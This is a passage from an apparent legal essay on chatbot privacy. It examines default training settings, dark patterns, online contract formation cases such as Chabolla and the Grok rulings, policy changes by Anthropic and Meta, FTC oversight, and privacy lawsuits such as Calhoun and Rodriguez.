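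An opt-in and an opt-out can use identical wording and differ only in the default setting. The results differ because changing a setting takes effort and attention, and because people tend to treat the default as normal or recommended. Suppose, for illustration, that the only users who would ever change a training setting are the 7% who had opted out in the UK survey cited by Tao and colleagues. If training were off by default, companies could train on the chats of 7% of users instead of 93%, even though the wording and users' opinions were the same. Real opt-in rates would be different because companies would advertise the switch, but the gap would probably still be large.

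The starting position also affects how much people value their privacy. Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues found that people were five times more likely to refuse cash for their data if they believed it was protected by default. People also valued privacy differently depending on whether the researchers asked what they would accept to give it up or what they would pay to gain it, and the gap was larger than is usual for other goods. Acquisti's team concluded that people's choices in the marketplace may not fully reflect how much privacy matters to them. This weakens the argument, often made by companies, that a low opt-out rate shows users are content, though a low opt-in rate would be no better as evidence that they object. Asking every new user to choose, with neither answer selected in advance, avoids some of this difficulty.

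A default can be open and easy to change, but some chatbot designs come close to dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users towards choices they would not make if the options were presented neutrally. According to *Position*, ChatGPT users who didn't want their chats used for training also had to give up their chat history until OpenAI separated the two controls in April 2024. Some users who cared about privacy presumably left training on to keep their old chats. X users had to go through three menus to reach the setting that kept their data out of Grok's training.

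Requests for feedback are harder to classify. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and *Position* notes that choosing one records the conversation. The user sees a question about two answers, not a request for everything they said before it, though OpenAI could reasonably say that anyone who compares answers knows they are helping to improve the product. Waldman (2018) similarly argues that the design of privacy policies can itself manipulate readers.

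### Improving notice or replacing it

Legal scholars disagree about whether better design is worth pursuing. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks critics have given up on notice too soon. In an abstract reproduced in Sovern's *Calo's Against Notice Skepticism*, he proposes "visceral" notice, which informs people through the experience of using a product rather than through text or symbols. For example, a 2009 bill in Congress would have required phone cameras to make a shutter sound so that people would know when someone was taking their photo.

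The experiments on wording do not refute Calo, because they tested only text. His idea suits some chatbot practices better than others. A shutter sound marks something happening nearby at that moment, but a contractor may read a chat weeks after Marta typed it. A company could notify her each time a reviewer opened one of her chats, and that would probably affect her more than any policy. But to send these notices, it would have to keep her chats linked to her account, which would make the review less private. Companies now say they remove that link before reviewers see the text.

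Ben-Shahar thinks disclosure has failed in every area of consumer protection and survives politically because it appeals to all sides and seems harmless. His alternative is modest. He told Congress that collecting data is not harmful in itself and that most consumers are happy to exchange their data for services. For data breaches, he suggested insuring people against fraud losses, which would not help someone whose complaint is that a stranger read about her illness.

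Daniel Solove of George Washington University argues that people cannot manage their privacy one company at a time, because there are too many companies and because harm often comes from combining facts that seemed harmless separately. He wants the law to give consent less weight and to limit what companies can do even when they have it. Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University and his co-author Neil Richards propose a duty of loyalty that would bar a company from using people's data, or designing its product, in ways that conflict with those people's interests. Under this duty, a chatbot company could remember Marta's tremor to give her better advice, but could not use it to sell her something she would be worse off buying.

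Some chief privacy officers have shared these doubts about consent. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed officers whom their peers considered leaders, in research also included in the Future of Privacy Forum collection. The officers said that focusing on procedure could lead companies to create consent processes that were often meaningless, and that they relied more on asking whether a practice would violate customers' expectations. They also predicted that consent would work less well as services became more personalised, as chatbots with memory are. Because these were leading officers describing their own work, other companies may have behaved less well.

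The main objection to loyalty is that somebody has to decide what users' interests are. Advertising based on symptoms is an easy case, but judges could reasonably disagree about whether training is loyal, since it does Marta little harm, may help other patients and certainly helps the company. Strict limits could also block uses that many people would accept if asked. Notice is attractive mainly because it gives users that choice, though Calo's critics answer that asking has rarely worked.

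Privacy policies would still be needed if data use were limited, because someone has to check whether companies respect the limits. Hintze's *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement* argues against replacing long statements with short ones. Long statements are nearly useless to Marta, but King and colleagues needed them to find out which companies said they trained on chats, and a regulator would need them too.

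## When has a user agreed, at sign-up and after a change?

Companies have a legal reason to care about how they design a notice. American judges examine sign-up screens, down to the colour of the links, to decide whether a user accepted the terms of service. If the user did not, the company cannot enforce those terms, including the clauses it most wants, which are usually about lawsuits. An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, a class action waiver stops users from suing as a group, and a forum selection clause names the courts that will hear a case. These clauses can determine whether users pursue a privacy dispute at all, because few people will pay a lawyer to pursue a small loss alone.

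### Notice and assent

The leading recent decision is *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc.* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states. The court's reading of California contract law matters to most large chatbot companies. The judges described four ways of presenting terms online.

| Format | What the user does | What courts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Uses a site that links to its terms somewhere | Refuse to enforce the terms |
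| Clickwrap | Ticks a box or clicks a button to agree | Enforce them |
| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through the full terms, then clicks to agree | Enforce them; this gives the strongest notice |
| Sign-in wrap | Signs up or continues past a line saying that this means agreement | Decide case by case |

To show that a user agreed to a sign-in wrap, the company must prove either that the user actually knew about the terms, or that the screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user did something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed assent. Courts judge the notice by its visual design and its context, meaning whether someone in that transaction would expect terms to apply.

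Neither part of the test depends on whether anyone read the terms. A user who saw a clear link and clicked "I agree" cannot avoid a clause by proving that they never opened the terms. Contract law can therefore bind the many people who skip them, but it puts the burden on companies when they design the screen. California courts do this because there is little evidence about what internet users expect, whereas companies completely control what their screens look like, and the Ninth Circuit repeated that reason in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026).

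Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription in January 2020 from ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. She sued when the company resumed its charges after a pandemic pause, and ClassPass said she had agreed to arbitrate. She had passed through three screens that mentioned the terms:

- The first asked for her email address. The notice was in the smallest type on the page, below a "Sign up with Facebook" button that she had no reason to read down to. The court found that it was not conspicuous.
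- The second asked for her name and told her that "by signing up" she agreed to the terms. The only button was labelled "Continue", and nothing explained which click counted as signing up.
- The third took her payment. It had the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" above a button labelled "Redeem now", close to a question about gift cards. Nothing connected the button with the agreement.

Two of the three judges held that no contract existed, because "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one." They said ClassPass could have fixed the wording by telling users that clicking a named button meant agreement. Judge Jay Bybee dissented, arguing that Chabolla had received three conspicuous notices and agreed three times, and that the majority would force companies to change screens much like ones the court had approved. He also warned, according to the law firm Hunton's *It's a Wrap*, that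 small differences between websites would now produce opposite results.

Later decisions have applied the requirement of clear assent strictly. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found no contract on another set of sign-in wraps. In the same court's *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), an alarm company told users they agreed to its terms "by submitting this number", but the button said "Next". The judges thought a user could reasonably believe that nothing was submitted until sign-up was finished. One of the two plaintiffs still had to arbitrate, because both sides accepted that he had agreed to the terms on a later form. One adequate screen can therefore bind a user even if several others don't. Conspicuous notice is not enough by itself, either. TCPAWorld's *"Get More Info" Is Not an Agreement* (2026) describes a July ruling in which the judge found the notice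 clear but refused to treat the user's click as assent.

### Grok's sign-up page and chat screen

In May 2026 a Californian, Austin Skaggs, brought a proposed class action against xAI. *Grok Lawsuit Alleges Chatbot Secretly Shares User Conversations With Google, Meta, TikTok* summarises his allegation that tracking code on Grok's website passed entire conversations to those companies for advertising. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms required, but Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on August 13.

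PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes both screens. The sign-up page had a black background and the heading "Create your account" above four stacked buttons for joining with X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was the line "Already have an account? Sign in", followed by empty space. At the very bottom, grey text said that "by continuing" the user agreed to the terms of service and privacy policy. The links were white and underlined.

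xAI called this a prominent banner beneath every button. Judge Freeman answered that users choose one button and have no reason to read the others. Even someone who chose Google, the lowest, would next see a line meant for people who already had accounts, and would probably stop there. White links barely stood out from light grey text, and the heading was white too, so the colour did not tell users that they could click. The one colourful item on the page was Google's logo, which drew the eye away from the notice.

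xAI also argued that Skaggs had agreed again each time he used Grok, because the chat screen told him that he accepted the terms "by messaging Grok". The box for typing was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with nothing in between. xAI told the court that the notice was directly beneath the box, which the judge called "patently untrue". On this screen the links had no underline either.

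xAI did win on context. Skaggs had created an account when he did not need one, and had used it repeatedly for questions about his finances and health. The judge thought such a person should expect terms to apply, and she counted the sensitivity of what he typed in xAI's favour. This is the reverse of how sensitivity works in contextual integrity, where it strengthens a person's claim that information should not travel further. Here it suggested that the user should have looked for the small print. It did not save xAI, because a user who expects terms still needs a notice that he is likely to see. The company lost the Texas court it had chosen, and the case stayed in San Jose. Whether Grok shared the conversations remained undecided.

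Devin Rose's case was about money instead of privacy, but the sign-up page was identical. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), he opened a free account in March 2025 and paid $30 that July for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He alleges that xAI renewed it without clear warning and made it too hard to cancel. xAI asked for arbitration, relying on the free account. On October 22, 2026, Judge Noël Wise denied the request and adopted Judge Freeman's reasoning about the page.

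Rose had clicked "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons, and Judge Wise found that he had no reason to read on. xAI argued that the page was so uncluttered that a reasonable user would see the whole column. The judge accepted that a clean page can focus attention, but said that users in the cases xAI cited had also needed to acknowledge the terms explicitly. Eric Goldman, a law professor, doubts that those precedents are as decisive as she suggested. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, also points out that the notice referred to "continuing" while the buttons said "Sign up with". She did not expressly address this mismatch, which is the kind that led to ClassPass's defeat. xAI lost the right to arbitrate, so Rose's proposed class action continues in court.

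xAI could have avoided both defeats cheaply. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, suggests putting the notice above the buttons or, better, requiring a second click to accept the terms. PPC Land quotes a lawyer, Rob Freund, who says that a mandatory checkbox would have removed the question altogether, and who notes that businesses resist checkboxes for fear of losing sign-ups. A company that makes this choice gets a smoother sign-up page and takes a greater risk that its terms are worthless.

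### Similar screens that courts accepted

Other judges have enforced terms on screens that look much like Grok's. In *LWA v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025) and *Kroskey v. Elevate Labs, LLC* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California, the federal trial court that heard the Grok cases, ordered arbitration based on sign-up pages for the apps Noom and Balance. The law firm Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two appeals court rulings that also reached different results.

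| Product | Where the notice was | What it looked like | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Bottom of the page, well below the buttons | Grey text, white links, black background | No contract |
| Noom | Bottom of the page | Grey text, white background | Arbitration |
| Balance | Bottom of the page | One sentence, links and all, in the same grey | Arbitration |
| LowerMyBills, a mortgage site | Directly below a "Calculate" button | Small text, blue links | Arbitration |
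| Zeus, a video service | Below two large red buttons | Small grey text among other notices | No contract |

Some of the differences make sense, since the LowerMyBills notice was beside the button and told users what clicking it meant. But Noom and Balance are hard to distinguish from Grok. Screen size may explain part of the difference, since Judge Wise remarked that a computer user must search a larger area than a phone user to find a notice at the edge. It can't explain all of it, because Skaggs signed up on the mobile page, according to PPC Land's timeline. The appeals court in the LowerMyBills case also applied California law and called the question of conspicuousness "close".

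These results support Judge Bybee's prediction. Even ClassPass has since won. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*, a judge in the Northern District of California sent another subscriber to arbitration after the company relied on her acceptance of its terms in 2019 and 2023. X, which shares an owner with Grok, has also won on its own sign-up page. A Connecticut man said he had joined through his Google account, but his lawsuit still had to go to the court named in X's terms (Goldman 2025, *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld*). PPC Land reports that X's links were blue and sat between the buttons. In a 2026 case reported by the National Law Review, families accused the game platform Roblox of secretly recording children's online interactions. The judge sent their claims to arbitration because the notices beside "Sign Up" and "Continue" were clear enough.

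### Terms and privacy policies raise separate questions

A user bound by the terms of service has not necessarily consented to everything in the privacy policy. People can easily treat accepting both as a single act because sign-up screens often mention them in one sentence, as Grok's does. The rulings above decide only whether a contract existed and therefore where the user could sue. Under the California regulations described earlier, accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent to an unexpected use of data.

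Someone who never accepted the terms may still have known about a practice, perhaps from a banner or a settings page. But the two questions share evidence. Hunton notes that businesses rely on the same screens to show that users consented to tracking, which is a strong defence to wiretapping claims. A judge who finds the line at the bottom of Grok's page too faint to create a contract may well find it too faint to show consent, but neither Grok ruling reached that conclusion.

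### Changing the terms for existing users

An existing user has already agreed to an earlier version, so the dispute is usually over whether a later one replaced it. Companies generally reserve the right to change their terms, as xAI does in its *Terms of Service* (2026). They then notify users of the new version and treat continued use as acceptance.

The Tile decision shows how little a user may need to do to accept new terms. Two women who said stalkers had followed them with Tile's tracking devices sued the company. Tile had emailed account holders in October 2023 to say that anyone who kept using its apps after November 26 would be agreeing to new terms, which sent all disputes to arbitration. One woman found the email months later in her spam folder. The other never knew about the email, and had downloaded the app again to look for a tracker she believed her stalker had planted. The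 Ninth Circuit held that both had agreed to the new terms by opening the app.

The judges reasoned that account holders should expect updates at the email address they gave, and that the email was clear, with a bold blue link. But they said Tile should have done more, such as requiring users to accept a pop-up on their next visit. Tile had also promised in its earlier terms not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless users expressly agreed. The court held that using the app after the email was express agreement, which is a very loose reading of "express." The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and the judges declined to say that a mass email would always be enough.

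Chen, who had no lawyer, sued X in New York after it closed his account, and X asked to move the case to Texas under terms it had updated in 2024. Chen had clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about the update. On October 15, 2026, the judge granted the move, finding that the pop-up had reasonably communicated the new terms. Goldman shows the pop-up to his students as a bad example because nothing in it tells users that "Got it" means "I accept", and he suspects that a competent lawyer might have changed the result.

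Chen's original terms addressed this objection by stating that using X after notice of a change counted as acceptance. On that view, clicking "Got it" only had to prove that he had seen the notice, which it does well. The argument is weaker for anyone whose original terms lacked such a clause. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that one plaintiff suing xAI opened his X account in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future revisions. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms.

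A company's right to change its terms can also be too broad. Goldman's post on Grok describes *Trimble v. Entrata*, an August 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. Tenants had ticked a box to accept a website's terms each time they paid rent through it, which is normally enough to show agreement. But the terms let the company change them without notice and bound tenants to the latest version as soon as they visited the site. The court held, over a dissent, that the company had promised nothing because it could escape its obligations at will, and refused to enforce the arbitration clause.

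Explicitly agreeing to an update can affect claims a user already has. Proskauer describes a case against Cleo AI, which runs a financial app. A 2019 screen with a "Continue" button did not bind any of the three remaining users. Two of them clicked "I agree" on a 2025 update after the lawsuit had begun, and the judge sent their existing claims to arbitration. The third, who had never seen the update, stayed in court, and Cleo has appealed that part of the ruling.

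### Anthropic's switch to training by default

When Anthropic decided in August 2025 to train on consumer chats, it asked existing users for permission through a pop-up and new users at sign-up. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to accept the new terms and choose whether to allow training. After that date, they could not continue using Claude until they chose. The five-year retention period described earlier applied to users who allowed training.

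The company said the data would make its systems better at detecting harmful content and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. It applied the change only to new or resumed chats, so old conversations stayed out of training if users left them alone. Resuming one, however, could bring in messages they had typed when the company promised not to train without an opt-in. If Marta had described her tremor in July 2025 and returned to the same conversation in November with training on, she might have allowed the company to train on her July message without realising it.

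Critics objected mainly to the pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a prominent black "Accept" button and a much smaller training switch that was already on. A hurried user could accept what looked like a routine update and allow training with the same click. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* calls the change "quiet" and advises users to opt out whenever they can.

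Calling the change "quiet" is unfair, since Anthropic published an announcement, showed users the choice and, as Wheeler recorded, emailed them. The criticism of the switch is stronger. Anthropic can reply that the setting was on the same screen as the button and that users can change it at any time. But its announcement described the update as giving users a choice. The click is good evidence that a user accepted the new terms, but because the switch allowed training by default, it is poor evidence that the user wanted to allow it.

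### Meta's use of AI chats for advertising

Meta (2025) announced on October 1 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the ads and other content they see. It began notifying users on October 7, by email and in its apps, and the change took effect on December 16 in most regions. Meta presented the change as an extension of what it already did. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots, just as they might after liking a page about hiking. Meta also said many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant.

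Meta excluded some subjects from ad targeting, including health, religion, sexual orientation, political views and trade union membership. The exclusion would cover Marta's tremor but not her trouble with her supervisor, unless it involved a union. Meta's wording covers ads and does not mention recommended posts. Meta also said it would not use WhatsApp chats to personalise a person's other accounts unless they had linked WhatsApp to them. The revised policy goes further than the announcement, because Facebook also records what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. If Marta's supervisor had a Facebook account, what she typed about him could become part of Meta's information about him.

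Thirty-six advocacy groups asked the FTC to suspend Meta's plan to use AI chats for targeted ads, in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). They complained that Meta was making money from chatbots "without even a basic opt-out mechanism" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*). Meta offered no way to opt in either, according to The Record's *Coalition calls on FTC to block Meta from using chatbot interactions*.

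Meta pointed to its ad preferences and feed controls, which let people adjust what they see but don't stop Meta from using their chats. The comparison with liking a page is limited, because a like is a signal to other people and a question to a chatbot usually isn't. Meta gave ten weeks' notice, more than Tile did, but a user who read the notice and objected could only stop using Meta's AI.

### What the FTC requires when a company changes its policy

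The FTC can act against a change even if every user accepted the new terms, because its power comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, not from contract. The earliest important case involved Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the agency accused Gateway of changing its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with other companies. The FTC's 2004 order barred Gateway from applying material changes to data it had already collected unless customers opted in.

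A 2012 order required Facebook, now Meta, to get users' express consent before sharing their private information more widely than their settings allowed. A 2020 order, which EPIC relied on in its letter, requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified product that uses consumer data, and to document and adopt safeguards. The 2020 duties gave the advocacy groups a reason to ask for an investigation, but they concern Meta's internal process and do not forbid it to use chats for advertising.

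Orders bind only the companies they name, so the FTC used a February 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*, to warn other firms that look to their own users for training data. The post said it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) explained that companies are tempted to do this because they need data and changing an existing policy is an easy way to get it.

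It is uncertain how far the current FTC stands behind the post. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that the agency had removed at least three posts about AI from Khan's time as chair. Neither that article nor Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* lists the post on quiet changes among those removed. Removing it would not change the law, because a blog post is not a rule and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices comes from Congress, but it might suggest that the agency was less interested in bringing such a case.

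The warning does not fit either company's 2025 change well. Both announced their plans in advance, and Anthropic limited its change to new and resumed chats. Meta said it would begin using people's conversations on December 16 but did not make clear whether that included earlier chats. If Meta used those too, the Gateway order would be a closer precedent, since people would have typed those messages under the old policy.

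## Does a disclosed practice defeat a privacy lawsuit against the company?

Disclosure often defeats a privacy lawsuit if the company described the practice in terms an ordinary user would have understood. American judges have dismissed lawsuits because of one general sentence in a privacy policy. They have let others continue because the company had told users something different in a help page, a product notice or the wording of a setting. In one of the lawsuits that continued, a jury awarded $425 million.

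### The claims users bring

Users usually bring several claims over the same conduct. One is intrusion upon seclusion, which judges developed without a statute. Chief Judge Sidney Thomas (2020) wrote in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation* that California requires the company to have intentionally intruded on a place, conversation or matter in which the user reasonably expected privacy, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Claims under the privacy right in California's constitution have similar elements, so judges consider the two together.

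The federal Wiretap Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act forbid outsiders from intercepting communications. Users may also sue for breach of contract if they think the company broke a promise about their data.

| Claim | What the user must show | What a disclosure can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | A highly offensive intrusion where the user reasonably expected privacy | Remove the expectation, or show consent |
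| Federal Wiretap Act | Someone intercepted the contents of a communication | Show consent; one side's consent is normally enough |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | An outsider learned the contents, or someone recorded a confidential conversation | Show consent, but every side must give it |
| Breach of contract | A binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss | Supply the promise, if the wording commits the company to anything |

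The user has to prove that the expectation of privacy was reasonable, but the company has to prove consent. Its consent defence is therefore weaker if a judge cannot tell whether the privacy policy covers the practice.

Wiretap law is a poor fit for most complaints about chatbots, because both statutes exempt a party to the communication. When Marta types to ChatGPT, OpenAI is the other party, so she would struggle to argue that OpenAI wiretapped her by storing her message or training on it. These laws matter more when a third party receives the message. Facebook argued that it was a party to its users' visits to other websites because their browsers sent it a separate copy of each page request. Judge Thomas's court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected this, holding that a company does not become a party by secretly duplicating a communication between two others. The Third Circuit, another federal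 appeals court, had ruled the other way. Many people who sue over AI products therefore look for an outsider, such as an advertising company, a contractor or the vendor of a call centre's software.

### When a general policy was enough

In Smith v. Facebook, decided in 2018, people who had visited health websites sued Facebook for tracking them there. Facebook had disclosed in its policy that it collected information when people used other sites that carried its services, including "information about the websites and apps you visit", and that it used its information about people to show them relevant ads. The Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable person who read this would understand the practice, and that the users had consented. The users also pointed to assurances in the health websites' policies, but the court answered that Facebook was "not bound by promises it did not make."

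Google won Hammerling v. Google in a similar way in March 2024. Users complained that the company had tracked what they did in other companies' apps. Google had disclosed that it collected data about activity on outside sites and apps that use its services. The Ninth Circuit held that the users therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy in that activity.

Both decisions are unpublished, so they don't bind other courts, but they are helpful precedents for chatbot companies. OpenAI's statement that it may use people's content to train its models is about as clear as the sentences that protected Facebook and Google. The health websites case also suggests that a general disclosure can cover sensitive subjects. If Marta had the training setting on and sued over ordinary training on her message about the tremor, she would probably lose.

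### When the company had promised something else

The 2020 Facebook case turned out differently because of a statement in Facebook's Help Center. Between May 2010 and September 2011, Facebook used features such as the "Like" button to collect the addresses of pages that users visited on other sites, even after they had logged out. Facebook had disclosed in its Data Use Policy that it received data when people visited sites with its services, including a user ID "if you are logged in to Facebook". The Help Center was more explicit: "If you log out of Facebook, we will not receive this information".

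A trial judge dismissed the whole case against Facebook, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of it, including the claims for intrusion and wiretapping. Judge Thomas wrote that the users had plausibly alleged that Facebook led them to expect no tracking after they logged out, and tracked them anyway. He also considered how much the data revealed, since a full web address can contain search terms and identify the exact article someone read. Facebook argued that users could have blocked its cookies, the small files that identify a browser, but he left that argument for a later stage. The company eventually settled for $90 million.

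The contract claim failed, however. Facebook's contract with its users, the Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, contained no promise about logged-out users. The Data Use Policy was not a contract because it gave users information and did not commit them to anything. Larkin, writing for a Berkeley law journal, points out that the same policy still gave users a reasonable expectation of privacy. The promise about app data in Rodriguez v. Google, which later reached a jury, was not a contract either, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses breach of contract claims in privacy class action* (2022).

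A company can rely on its privacy policy to show that users consented, while denying that the policy gives them any contractual rights. This advantage is smaller when the terms of service incorporate the policy. Google's terms did so in a dispute about its Chrome browser, and the users' contract claim lasted much longer.

Chrome's sync feature copies a user's bookmarks, passwords and open tabs to their Google account. Google told users in its Chrome Privacy Notice that personal information held in the browser "won't be sent to Google" unless they turned on sync. The plaintiffs had not turned it on, but they alleged that when they visited sites containing Google's code, Chrome still sent Google their browsing history, IP addresses and cookies that identified them.

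Google relied on its general Privacy Policy, where it disclosed collecting information when people visited sites that use its advertising services. It also cited a 2016 banner and the agreement that new account holders accepted. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, heard seven and a half hours of evidence, including expert testimony, on whether the collection was specific to Chrome. She found that nearly all of the collection also happened in other browsers, concluded that the general policy governed, and ruled that the users had consented.

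In *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* (2024), Judge Milan Smith reversed that ruling for the Ninth Circuit. He explained that the test is what a reasonable user with the sophistication of the general public, not of "an experienced business lawyer", would understand from the disclosures. The company must explicitly notify users of the conduct, and consent covers only that conduct or something substantially the same. Disclosures do not establish consent if a user could plausibly read them as leaving the practice out. The trial judge had relied on a technical distinction that few users knew about, and Google had not tied its promise to what other browsers did.

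Google reasonably argued that "personal information" in the Chrome notice meant only the kinds of data that sync copies, such as bookmarks. The judges held that users could reasonably have understood the words more broadly, and that a jury should decide between the two readings. The earlier wins for Facebook and Google did not help, because the users in those cases had not identified a notice from the company that could contradict its general policy.

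Companies often do not dispute that they collected data and instead point to several policies, according to MLex's *Google's loss in Chrome users' US lawsuit over syncing will have reverberations*. That defence is now riskier for companies with many products and documents. A chatbot company may have a broad privacy policy, a help page on training, a label on a switch and a blog post saying it values privacy, and a plaintiff needs only one of them to contradict the others.

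### The Rodriguez verdict

A jury considered the consent defence in a case about Google's Web & App Activity setting. An additional control under that setting covered activity "from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". Many people switched it off, but Google still received data from other companies' apps through Firebase, a set of software tools that developers build into apps. Its analytics tool was in 60% of the top apps.

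Google said that it stored this data under random identifiers, separately from people's accounts. It had told users on the settings page that they could choose which settings "will save data in your Google Account", so in its view switching the setting off only stopped data from being saved to the account. It also said that its privacy policy distinguished personal information from information that no longer identifies anyone. Google also relied on a window headed "Are You Sure?" that appeared when people switched the setting off. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* (2025), the window included a link to "learn about the data Google continues to collect and why".

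In *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to rule for Google on these arguments before trial. He found that Google had nowhere made reasonably clear that the switch controlled only whether data was linked to an account. Google cited its win in the Hammerling case, but he answered that here it had used almost the same words to describe data it would *not* save when the switch was off. He also noted that Google employees had raised concerns, which Courthouse News reports dated from 2017 to 2020, and he thought their doubts tended to show that the wording was ambiguous.

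In September 2025 the jury found Google liable for intrusion upon seclusion and invasion of privacy, and rejected its defence that users had consented. It cleared Google under a computer access statute and declined to award punitive damages. The jury had seen a survey commissioned by Google, in which participants expected that turning the setting off would stop Google from saving their activity, and an email in which an employee called the wording "very deceptive". The foreperson, Michael Bowman, told reporters that the average user "is probably a skimmer" and that the consent language should have been more obvious.

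The award was $425.7 million for 98 million people, or about $4.34 each. The plaintiffs had asked for $31.15 billion, about $318 each. In August 2026, the judge denied the plaintiffs a new trial and denied Google judgment in its favor, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). Google has appealed, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so an appeals court may still overturn the award.

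The plaintiffs in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026) then asked the judge, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, to make Google stop collecting the data, delete what it had, and destroy any algorithms or models built with it. He refused all three requests. He reasoned that collecting the data was not unlawful in itself, because the violation came from misrepresenting the practice. Google had since added a statement at the top of the settings page that, "regardless of these settings, Google can collect and use data" not associated with the user's account. The plaintiffs objected that "can" was vaguer than "will", but he replied that no reasonable user would take "can" to mean that the choice was the user's.

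So one easily added sentence allowed the practice to continue. The judge also thought the damages already compensated people for Google's future use of the data. If another judge took the same approach in a chatbot case, users whom the company misled about training might win money without getting their conversations removed from the model.

ChatGPT's training switch is the closest comparison among chatbots. A user who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" could argue, as the Rodriguez plaintiffs did, that the company kept doing what the switch appeared to stop. OpenAI has a better answer than Google did, because its help page plainly lists the exceptions. But the jury was not persuaded by information Google had put behind a link.

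### Lawsuits over AI products

Ambriz v. Google is the main ruling on whether an AI vendor can be a wiretapper. Callers to companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's call centre software had listened to their customer service calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. California requires consent from everyone in the conversation, and the callers said nobody had told them about Google. Google argued that it was a tool of the companies they had called, much like a tape recorder.

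Trial judges in California disagree about this argument. Some accept it unless the vendor has actually used the conversations for its own purposes. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin asked instead whether the vendor could do so, for example by improving its AI models. She found that the callers had adequately alleged that Google could, and refused to dismiss the case, but she did not find that Google had trained on any call.

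Her test favours users because outsiders can rarely discover what a vendor did with a recording, but can often read what its contract allows. But the test may also make a vendor liable for a use that never happened. Vendors could reduce that risk by giving up any right to use the conversations, though some would lose data they want.

Consent is harder to prove in these cases, and in cases about meeting software, because the person complaining may never have used the vendor's product. Otter.ai faces claims that it trained its transcription tool on conversations, and a more recent complaint alleges that a notetaking bot from Granola joined video calls without participants' knowledge. In *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, the lawyer Jennifer Ruehr advises companies to assess such products as tools that capture communications and carry wiretap risks. Otter's terms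 can bind the customer who brings the notetaker, but a colleague on the same call has not accepted them. Marta's supervisor would be in a similar position if his name and conduct appeared in a transcript.

A user of the ChatGPT website alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff of the federal court in San Diego to dismiss the suit, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). It argued that the user had accepted terms and a privacy policy that "expressly inform users" that the company may disclose information about their use, including prompts, to third parties.

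Under the Calhoun standard, OpenAI would have to show that a reasonable user would understand its disclosure about "third parties" to cover sending queries to Meta and Google. The term is broad, and readers might take it to mean hosting companies or payment processors, but Facebook won in 2018 with wording that was also broad. The date of the plaintiff's queries may matter, since OpenAI's policy of April 30, 2026 refers to outside marketing partners. The similar suit against xAI over tracking code on Grok's website raises the same issue, but xAI has already failed to show that its sign-up page bound the plaintiff in that case.

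Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over Project Lily, OpenAI's programme of contractors who rate real conversations. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were and let "strangers" at outside companies review the chats without consent, Law360 reports. OpenAI disclosed human access on a specific help page but said little about it in its general policy. This reverses the pattern in Calhoun, the Chrome case, where Google disclosed the practice in its general policy but appeared to deny it in a specific notice.

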